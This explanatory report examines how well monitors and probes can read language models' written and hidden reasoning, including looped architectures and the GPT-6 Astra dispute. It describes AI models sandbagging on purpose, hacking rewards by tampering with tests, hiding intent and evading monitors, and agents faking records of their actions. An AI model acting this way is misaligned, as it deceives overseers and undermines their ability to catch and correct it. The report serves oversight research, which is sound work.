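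Two MMLU subjects concern ethics and have an answer key, so they provide a little evidence about looping. When Ouro went from one loop to four, its accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.9% on moral disputes but only from 24.4% to 26.3% on moral scenarios. The moral scenarios scores are close to what guessing among four options would produce, so they can't show whether looping changes a moral view the model holds. By comparison, accuracy on elementary mathematics rose from 31.0% to 79.1%.

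### Acting on a stated judgement

A model may also judge an action wrong and then choose it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether thinking about what is at stake makes a model's actions match its own judgement. As a control, the models did a non-moral task of the same length before choosing, which separates the effect of moral deliberation from the effect of writing more text.

Deliberation narrowed the gap between judgement and action in OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, the two models with a clear gap. Compared with the control task, it reduced choices that went against the model's judgement by about 28% in OLMo-3 and 70% in Llama-3.1. The reductions were almost the same, 27% and 68%, when the scenario put no pressure on the model to act wrongly. Deliberation therefore seems to have made the models act on their judgement more often in general, and there is no clear sign that it made them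 especially resistant to pressure.

OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the 512-token limit only 8% of the time, so most of its choices came from unfinished reasoning. Just naming the relevant moral norm produced about a third of the effect in that model. A model with a bad moral view would score better under this standard if it acted on that view more consistently.

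## How much can an overseer read of written and of hidden reasoning?

An overseer who wants to know why a model refused a request or changed a verdict needs some record of how it reached that decision. Written reasoning provides one, though parts may be missing. Built-in iteration leaves only hidden states, which someone has to decode. The first reader of written reasoning is usually a monitor, a second language model that reads many runs and flags suspicious ones for people or software to block or review.

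### Why hard tasks should leave a trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has to do part of its hardest reasoning in text, because the fixed depth of a single forward pass limits how long a chain of reasoning it can carry out. Sabotaging a project or secretly copying a model's weights to another computer probably takes long chains of planning, part of which a monitor could read.

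Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from the propensity to think out loud, which is a model's habit of writing out reasoning it could have done internally. Monitors have caught misbehaving models whose traces contained phrases such as "Let's hack", but nobody knows how many of those models needed to write their plans down. Training that rewards shorter reasoning could weaken the habit, but the necessity lasts as long as the network's design stays the same.

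Even when a model has to write out reasoning to solve a task, the text may contain only part of that reasoning. The model could write out the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest internally, or use words in senses that readers don't know. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning, especially if people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks.

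Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor written reasoning fragile because ordinary development could remove it. If developers scale up reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, the text may drift away from readable English. Training the reasoning to look a certain way may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Looped models and continuous thought could also reduce the need to write reasoning out, since they can perform longer chains of computation between written tokens (the opaque serial depth defined earlier).

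Ordinary progress may have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models could solve more without written reasoning if their base models predicted text better, and that some architecture changes also helped. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scales them up, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that this has already happened with GPT-6 Astra. Models can also learn to adjust their written reasoning when a prompt asks them to or when they expect someone to read it.

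Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to adopt a new architecture. They would still accept some changes to written reasoning, because some kinds of training on it might make models safer.

### OpenAI's tests

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what really happened in each run. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) presents a set of OpenAI tests that establish this in three ways.

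Intervention tests run the same task with and without a change to the prompt. In one test, the changed prompt tells the model that its developers won't deploy it if they discover it has advanced cybersecurity knowledge. If the model then does worse, the monitor should find reasoning about the warning. In one trace, the model wrote that it would choose option C in order to be wrong. A single wrong answer could be an honest mistake, so these tests compare rates over many runs.

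Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. If a model solves a problem that requires the Chinese remainder theorem, the monitor should find the theorem in its reasoning. Outcome-property tests use tasks in which the result shows what the model must have done. For example, if a coding task is impossible but its tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with something.

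Guan and colleagues score the monitor as

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags runs that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag runs that lack it. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs, and the monitor flags 15 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. Its rates are 0.75 and 0.95, and their product gives a score of 0.71. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

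This score stays the same however often the model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. F1, the measure used for the Sokoban plans, would give the same monitor 0.77 in this example but only 0.36 if the model cheated in 20 of 1,000 runs. However, the score doesn't show how many of a monitor's alarms will be false. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs will raise about 500 false alarms for every harmful run. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

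Guan and colleagues showed their usual monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, either a model's reasoning alone, its actions and final answer alone, or all of these. The monitor did much better with the reasoning alone than with the actions and answer alone, and generally did best with everything. Guan and colleagues suggest using the result without reasoning as a baseline for how well overseers could monitor models that stopped writing out their reasoning. This baseline doesn't include anything that probes could recover from the hidden states.

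Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore choose a smaller model that reasons at length over a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can roughly match the larger one and is easier to monitor, but it takes more computation. Monitors also improved on many tests when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the model's reasoning about them.

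Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in these tests. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on this question as inconsistent. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability rose with reinforcement learning on tasks of medium difficulty but barely rose with training on very hard tasks.

### Missing and unreadable steps

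A monitor that reads only the reasoning can miss whatever the model leaves out. In one run of OpenAI's impossible coding task, the model tampered with the tests and told the user it had made the fix, but its reasoning contained no sign of the deception. A model can also follow a cue without mentioning it, as in Turpin and colleagues' experiments.

Sometimes the relevant text is present but hard to interpret. According to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, GPT-5 has written gibberish in its reasoning. Samples published by OpenAI are closer to ordinary English but still strange, with phrases such as "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". In another sample, the model considers how software might score its response but refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so a reader can't tell whether it thinks researchers are testing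 or training it.

Guan and colleagues reason that if such text hides something the monitor needs, the monitor's score should fall. That works for properties researchers have thought to test, but an overseer may also want to notice something unexpected.

### When training acts on the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives a reason to expect candid reasoning when training rewards only final answers. Such training does not penalise anything a model writes in its reasoning, and it favours text that helps the model reach a rewarded answer. The argument does not hold if the reward depends on the reasoning.

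*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested basing part of the reward on a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning. The aim was to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, for example by tampering with tests. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, they still hacked the reward at a significant rate but kept their intent out of their written reasoning.

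Google later measured a similar loss of candour. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning and was not part of any production model. According to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common.

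If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and openly described ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. An overseer who counted only the described hacks would have seen a slight improvement while the silent ones quadrupled. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed about the same, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change, although this is a comparison of only two runs.

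Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 8% figure measures exposure, not how much less candid the traces became.

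Hiding the reasoning from the reward only partly solves the problem, because training on final answers alone can still make the reasoning look safe. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because each answer depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both. The paper offers a countermeasure for each, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

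### Training for monitorability

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The training software then calculates how likely each output would be after every trace in the group:

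reward = [log P(output after its own trace) − log (average P(output) over all traces)] / output length

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero, because the trace adds no information beyond the prompt. The software caps the highest rewards in each group so that training concentrates on the least informative traces.

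This reward alone might lead a model to develop a private code that predicts its outputs but that a reader can't understand. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty if the outputs that follow a given trace differ too much from the original model's. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one.

Their hardest test began with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor. The table shows the results after different kinds of further training. The last column shows the result of applying Guan and colleagues' formula to the average rates.

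| Further training | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheats flagged | Other programs flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| Without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

The longer-reasoning model's traces were about as long as the full method's, so length explains little of the improvement. The version without the penalty scores highest, but its monitor wrongly flags a fifth of the programs that do not cheat, and the model writes fewer than half as many correct programs.

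With the full method, the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. But undetected cheating fell from about 85 to about 17 in every 100 programs, mostly because the model cheated less often. Anwar and colleagues paired traces from one version of the model with program-writing from the other, and found that the gain came mainly from new traces that even the original model would have turned into correct code. So the training changed the model's behaviour and also made it easier to see.

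In another test, GPT-OSS-120B had learned to hide product defects from customers and to disguise its reasons. Training reduced explicit denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of replies about defective products, and the share of these denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method recovered less monitorability when the problem was compressed reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, then used Emmons and colleagues' ratings of legibility and completeness to measure how much of the lost monitorability they could restore. On GPQA-Diamond, they recovered 56.3% of the loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME, they recovered only 23.6%. Rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the method in this case.

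Better monitoring does not necessarily mean that the written reasoning had more influence on the answer. On a set of ethical questions, only 15% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces contained a passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. After training, the share was 18%, a difference well within the margin of error.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models to describe how a change to the prompt influenced them. All three of its training methods generally raised monitoring scores, by amounts that depended on the model and monitor. Nobody yet knows how well such gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

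Anwar and colleagues also compared text monitors with probes. Both used a seven-billion-parameter model's unfinished reasoning to predict whether its reply to a harmful request would be safe. The balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of a Qwen monitor that read the text rose from 63.8% to 74.6% after the training, while that of a probe on the hidden states rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. The probe scored higher both before and after the training, so hidden states can be worth reading even when the model writes out its reasoning. However, the researchers had trained the probe on labelled examples of this task.

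### Decoding hidden steps

When a model reasons in hidden states, an overseer can either translate the states into text or train a probe to detect a particular behaviour without translating them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried translation with Coconut and CODI on grade-school arithmetic, where they knew the expected steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the ten most likely tokens from each hidden step, then worked backwards from the answer to see whether the numbers in each calculation appeared before its result. One problem was to find the total time spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's hidden steps, 30, 40 and 70 each appeared as the top token at some point.

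Across four models, the researchers found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the model answered correctly, when any number in the question could fill a gap in the solution. Without that allowance, the rate was 65% for Coconut built on GPT-2 but only 8% to 17% for the other three models, because they mostly stored results and not the numbers used to calculate them. The researchers also searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches were not just due to the large number of decoded tokens.

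An overseer usually doesn't have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for calculations that could explain each decoded result, then tested them by changing a number in the question. If a hidden step encodes 10 × 3, changing the 10 to 12 should change the decoded 30 to 36. For Coconut built on GPT-2, they could confirm a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% if it had to pass all three.

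The method did up to 62 percentage points worse on wrong answers, so it helps an overseer least when the model has made a mistake, although a missing solution can itself be a warning sign. The method also did worse with a larger Coconut model built on Llama. Both Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may have encouraged them to store familiar steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn hidden reasoning during pretraining may be harder to decode.

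*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, examined one such model, Huginn, and tracked how highly its hidden states ranked the intermediate and final results of arithmetic problems. The researchers decoded the states with the logit lens and through the model's own exit layers. The rankings depended heavily on the decoder and on which layer of the block they examined, and they found little sign of a clear sequence from intermediate results to final ones. An overseer can decode Huginn's current prediction after any loop, but the prediction doesn't come with readable intermediate steps.

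### Detecting whether a model followed a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) make the most direct comparison of written and hidden reasoning in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The hint always gave the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it switched to the hinted answer when given the hint. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

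All the models were based on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. One type answered directly, one wrote out short reasoning, and two used hidden steps, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. The written reasoning consisted only of equations on GSM8K, and of facts supporting the answer on ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with human explanations.

The original models differed widely in how they responded to hints. On GSM8K, a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every model to use hints and saved versions at different stages, so they could compare models that relied on hints to similar degrees. By the end, every model scored above 93% when given a hint, and accuracy without a hint was about the same as before the training.

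The simplest monitor flagged every answer that matched the hint. The others were a Qwen3-14B model prompted to read the written reasoning, language models fine-tuned to classify text, and probes on the hidden states at the answer tokens. For the models with hidden steps, the text classifiers were given either the answer alone or the steps decoded with the logit lens.

The table gives the AUC for the fine-tuned classifiers and the probes. The first figure in each pair is for the benchmark the monitor was trained on and is calculated from the published changes. The second is for a new benchmark, either SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) or SIQA (questions about social situations).

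| Model and what the monitor reads | GSM8K → SVAMP | ECQA → SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer: text | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| Direct answer: hidden states | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning: text | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: hidden states | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI: answer text | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| CODI: decoded steps | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
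| CODI: hidden states | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| *SIM-CoT*: answer text | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
| *SIM-CoT*: decoded steps | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| *SIM-CoT*: hidden states | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

On GSM8K, the probes did about equally well on all four types of model, and decoding the hidden steps brought the text classifiers close to that level. On ECQA, the monitor of written reasoning had no advantage. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or hidden.

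The two tasks differ in how easily a model can justify the hinted answer. In mathematics, the model's answer contradicted its last calculation in 79% of the cases where it had relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. A monitor that flagged only these contradictions would score 0.76 (0.79 × 0.96) on Guan and colleagues' measure. On ECQA, the model could usually write plausible support for the hinted option, so its reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of hint-following cases, compared with 7% of the others. A monitor that flagged only these omissions would score 0.24, no better than tossing a coin.

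To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-following ECQA cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, which created a contradiction. The text classifier's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

*SIM-CoT* supervises every hidden step, but this did not make the model easier to monitor. Reading the steps through its own decoder did not help the monitors on GSM8K, and on ECQA the decoder's output collapsed into a repeated phrase beginning "People".

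The hidden-step models also became harder to monitor on new questions about everyday life. The probe score for *SIM-CoT* fell from 0.78 on ECQA to 0.53 on SIQA, barely better than guessing, while the score for written reasoning fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. On familiar mathematics, hidden and written reasoning were about equally easy to monitor.

This evidence all comes from small models with short reasoning. Their written solutions contained a few equations or facts, while current reasoning models may write thousands of tokens. The study did not include looped models. Earlier experiments found that hidden steps may not affect the result on question answering, so the monitors may have had little reasoning to detect there.

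### What the probe has learned

A probe can score well without detecting anything about the reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward. Probes on the hidden states detected the exploit with an AUC of 1.0 after every loop. But probes on the input alone also scored 1.0, as did probes on the model before its reinforcement learning. A single bit recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes could therefore succeed by recognising the leak in the input, and the loops added no information.

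Ferreira and colleagues avoid this problem because every run given to their monitors contains a hint, but their design allows another shortcut. The hint is always correct, so once a model follows nearly every hint, it counts as relying on one mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong. A probe could then do well by identifying questions that are hard for the model, without detecting how the model used the hint. That may be why the best ECQA probe was the one for the model that did no intermediate reasoning. Fatima recommends comparing any probe across loops with one that uses only the input, and a similar control would help here.

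Ferreira and colleagues also tested probes that read only the reasoning. On GSM8K, these did better than text classifiers on hidden steps but mostly worse on written ones. Scores on ECQA were generally lower. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ramjee in which a probe on the hidden steps of a Coconut-style model detected harmful reasoning that was not evident from its answer, though that model had a planted backdoor.

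Written reasoning can also be monitored without labelled examples, an advantage that these scores only partly reflect. Given only a prompt, Qwen3-14B detected hint-following in the written GSM8K solutions with an AUC of about 0.88, while every monitor of hidden reasoning in the study had to be trained on labelled examples of hint-following. An overseer can prepare such examples only for behaviour that someone has thought to look for, but a person or language model reading ordinary text may notice a problem nobody expected.

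## What is known about oversight of deployed models that may use recurrence?

OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read its models' written reasoning. In September 2026, a report that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, does part of its reasoning in a loop raised doubts about how long those monitors would keep working. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because OpenAI has published many measurements of how well Astra can be monitored but very little about how it built the model.

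### The report and OpenAI's reply

The dispute began on 1 September 2026 with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. An unnamed person who knew about Astra's development told the outlet that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, the looping design described earlier. The technique improved Astra's performance but meant that it and similar models would reveal less of their reasoning. According to the article, this was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself, and people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried about developers who might take the technique further.

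Safety researchers reacted within hours. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". (Neuralese is an informal name for reasoning in hidden states that people cannot read.) Greenblatt thought that Astra probably used only limited looping and still depended on written reasoning. He mainly feared that developers would keep adding loops until models reasoned almost entirely in hidden states.

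Greenblatt also drew on a recent case he had helped to investigate, a July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, partly because the agents had faked some records of their own actions. He argued that with enough hidden reasoning, such agents could have developed a detailed false story without any sign of it in the text.

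In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) reported that several experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy and extend the technique. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He agreed that monitoring written reasoning was becoming harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. The reply reassured some critics, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Larsen had called the report very bad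 if true, but now described the design as less bad than he had assumed.

Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI referred further questions to Pachocki's post. The closest thing to confirmation is Kahn's report that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later. Three months on, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. Astra therefore seems likely to loop to some extent, but how many layers it repeats, and how often, is not public.

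### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI published a safety report on Astra, called a system card, on 3 September. On OpenAI's standard tests, described in the previous section, Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra also wrote less reasoning overall, so monitors had less to read.

The largest change was in how well the model could control its own reasoning text. Researchers test this by telling a model what its reasoning may or may not contain and checking whether it complies. Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can leave content out of its reasoning on request could also leave out what a monitor is looking for.

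When Astra had a harmful task and the prompt mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, it shortened that reasoning more than it did on other tasks and occasionally escaped detection, even without detailed instructions for doing so. In another test, OpenAI told the model to deliberately do badly on an evaluation and hide it. Astra succeeded often enough that OpenAI concluded it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if the model ever tried this covertly.

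Monitors that were also given the model's actions did much better. Tomek Korbak, lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that these monitors still worked reliably. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor. Actions are less help in detecting deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer given on purpose can look the same as an honest mistake.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide difficult reasoning inside ordinary text by giving it secret mathematics problems to solve alongside its main task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected them. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the danger is largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong, because many plans include steps that look harmless, such as working out when a process will restart. A model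 could write down those steps and leave out only their purpose. A secret mathematics problem is hard to disguise in this way because every step is off topic.

### Counting opaque serial depth

Pachocki's reply relies on a notion of depth similar to opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable tokens. To measure opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding 8,192 numbers therefore counts as 13 operations in sequence, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on. If several circuits compute the same function, they use the depth of the shallowest one of reasonable size. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so published figures are upper bounds.

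For a standard transformer, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

D is the number of values in a hidden state, T is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. For a model with 100 layers, hidden states of 8,192 values and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations, so the whole model has a depth of 8,600. The table compares this model with variants of the same width.

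| Design | Layers between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, 100 layers | 100 | 8,600 |
| Same model, all layers run twice | 200 | 17,200 |
| Same model, half the layers run twice | 150 | 12,900 |
| Only 50 layers, all run twice | 100 | 8,600 |
| Plain model writing 10,000 tokens | 100 | 8,600 |
| Plain model taking 1,000 steps of continuous thought | 100,000 | 8,600,000 |

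The model that writes out its reasoning performs up to 86 million sequential operations over 10,000 tokens, far more than the looped models. Its opaque depth stays at 8,600 because it produces a readable token after every pass. In the fourth row, looping makes the model smaller but not deeper. The total number of layers each token passes through therefore matters more for oversight than whether the developer uses loops.

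Pachocki's figure fits any of the first four rows if GPT-4 was about as deep as the plain model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into an absolute depth. Doubling depth is a tiny increase compared with what continuous thought would allow, but Redwood Research finds that depth has grown so slowly in open models that doubling it through looping would equal years of ordinary scaling. None of the open reasoning models it examined has a depth above 17,000.

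A model's opaque depth depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing. Redwood Research uses a permissive version of the second test, which counts tokens as readable if the model first learned them from ordinary text or similar material, even if later reinforcement learning turns the reasoning into gibberish. Under this definition, a developer can calculate the depth before training starts, but a model with a low opaque depth can still be very hard to monitor.

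### When hidden depth grows with the text

The table assumes that each loop keeps its own KV cache (the stored keys and values for earlier tokens). In an ordinary model, layer 30 reads what layer 30 stored for earlier tokens. Information can move up through the layers or across to a later token, but never back down, so the longest chain of hidden computation runs once from the bottom layer to the top.

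The same holds for a looped model that stores separate keys and values for every loop. Each loop reads what the same loop stored for earlier tokens, and the chain still ends at the top of the last loop. But storing a separate set for every loop takes a lot of memory, so developers have a reason to keep only one.

If a looped model keeps only the results from its last loop on each token, it can read them when it starts its first loop on the next token. A result from late in the computation for one token is then available early in the computation for the next, without being written as text. The model can build on that result in its second loop, store the new result and pass it to the following token in the same way.

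If a block of 50 layers runs twice, each new token can add 50 layers to the hidden chain. After 10,000 tokens, the chain could be about 500,000 layers long instead of 100. In general, a block of B layers that runs r times can add (r − 1) × B layers per token, so an ordinary model, with r = 1, adds none. The model still writes a readable token at every step, but the chain does not have to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute the large opaque depth of continuous thought to the same kind of downward path.

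Ouro can write its answers this way with little loss of accuracy, but that does not show that it reasoned along the longer path, which it had no training to use. Reinforcement learning on a model with this kind of memory might teach the model to use that path. Keeping only the first loop's memory, as LoopCoder-v2 largely does, avoids the problem because later loops then read earlier results, and no results pass from later loops back to earlier ones.

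In recurrent layers such as Mamba's, each token's hidden state depends on the previous token's, so a simple count of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. But Redwood Research notes that the same states can be computed in parallel by combining many steps at once, which increases depth only moderately. A looped block of attention layers has no obvious shortcut of this kind.

OpenAI has not said how Astra stores its keys and values. In his short reply, Pachocki did not specify whether his figure covers a single pass or includes hidden paths across the whole text. If OpenAI counted only a single pass, a model that shared its last loop's keys and values could stay within a factor of two of GPT-4 by that measure and still have an opaque depth that grows with every token it writes.

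### How much does recurrence explain?

If looping has weakened monitoring of Astra, the clearest sign should be that the model can solve harder problems without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with mathematics problems. It estimates how long a strong competition student would need for each problem and finds the hardest ones a model can solve without written working. AISI's figure for Astra in the system card was about 30 minutes.

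AISI returned to the question in a report of 2 December. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the report now put the figure for Astra at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had passed about 6 minutes. Either way, the jump is at least fivefold. That may be an overestimate, because AISI had little time for the September test and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

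These minutes measure how hard a problem is for a student and do not convert directly into depth. On a problem where each step needs the previous result, doubling the depth allows at most twice as many steps. On others, such as Merrill and Sabharwal's task of tracking shuffled objects, a few extra layers allow many more steps. A model only twice as deep as GPT-4 could therefore improve by much more than a factor of two on some tasks, so Pachocki's figure does not rule out a large effect from looping.

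Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published on 6 September, that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He named three causes, and architecture was not among them. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so training can put indirect pressure on the reasoning too. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models more capable without any written reasoning.

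Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, makes a point close to the last of these, that stronger models need less scratch work. A model that recognises a type of problem can skip steps that a weaker one has to write out, just as a student who has learned a theorem doesn't have to derive it again. This could explain shorter reasoning in any strong model, looped or not, but it does less to explain why Astra shortened its reasoning most when it was being monitored and doing something harmful.

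OpenAI studied the causes more systematically in its 10 November report. The researchers used two stand-ins for monitorability, both of which they call imperfect: a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its reasoning contains. They found that pretraining and architecture affect the first, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase the second.

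In a study published in March 2026, OpenAI found that models' control over their reasoning fell with reinforcement learning. Korbak reported that Astra's control instead rose as this training went on, which had not happened in previous models. A model's architecture normally stays the same throughout reinforcement learning, so looping alone can't explain a rise during that stage. It could still have contributed, for example by giving the model more room to work out internally what it had been told not to write. Korbak also found that across several generations of models, those that could do more without written reasoning had more control over what they wrote.

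The effect of pretraining is harder to separate from that of looping. Researchers usually measure pretraining by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log P(next token))

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently perform better when answering without written reasoning, and adds that architectural improvements can raise this performance further. But looping can also lower perplexity, as it did in Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments. If looping also lowered Astra's perplexity, part of what OpenAI attributes to better pretraining is also an effect of recurrence.

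A fair test would train a looped and an ordinary model to the same perplexity on the same data, then give both the same problems without letting either write out its reasoning. Any remaining difference would come from the design. OpenAI could run this comparison, but its summary of the November study gives no figure for Astra's loops. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. This claim is weaker than the early alarm, but it still conflicts with OpenAI's position that architecture had little to do with the decline. Pachocki and Korbak's explanations are plausible, partly backed by data, and probably account for much of the change, but the public evidence is not enough to quantify the rest.

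### A decline beyond one model

AISI's December report covers models from several developers. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI had predicted this kind of weakening in May. Its researchers study these properties in models before release because no developer can yet guarantee that an agent will behave as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

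凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly instructed the models to leave the content out, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

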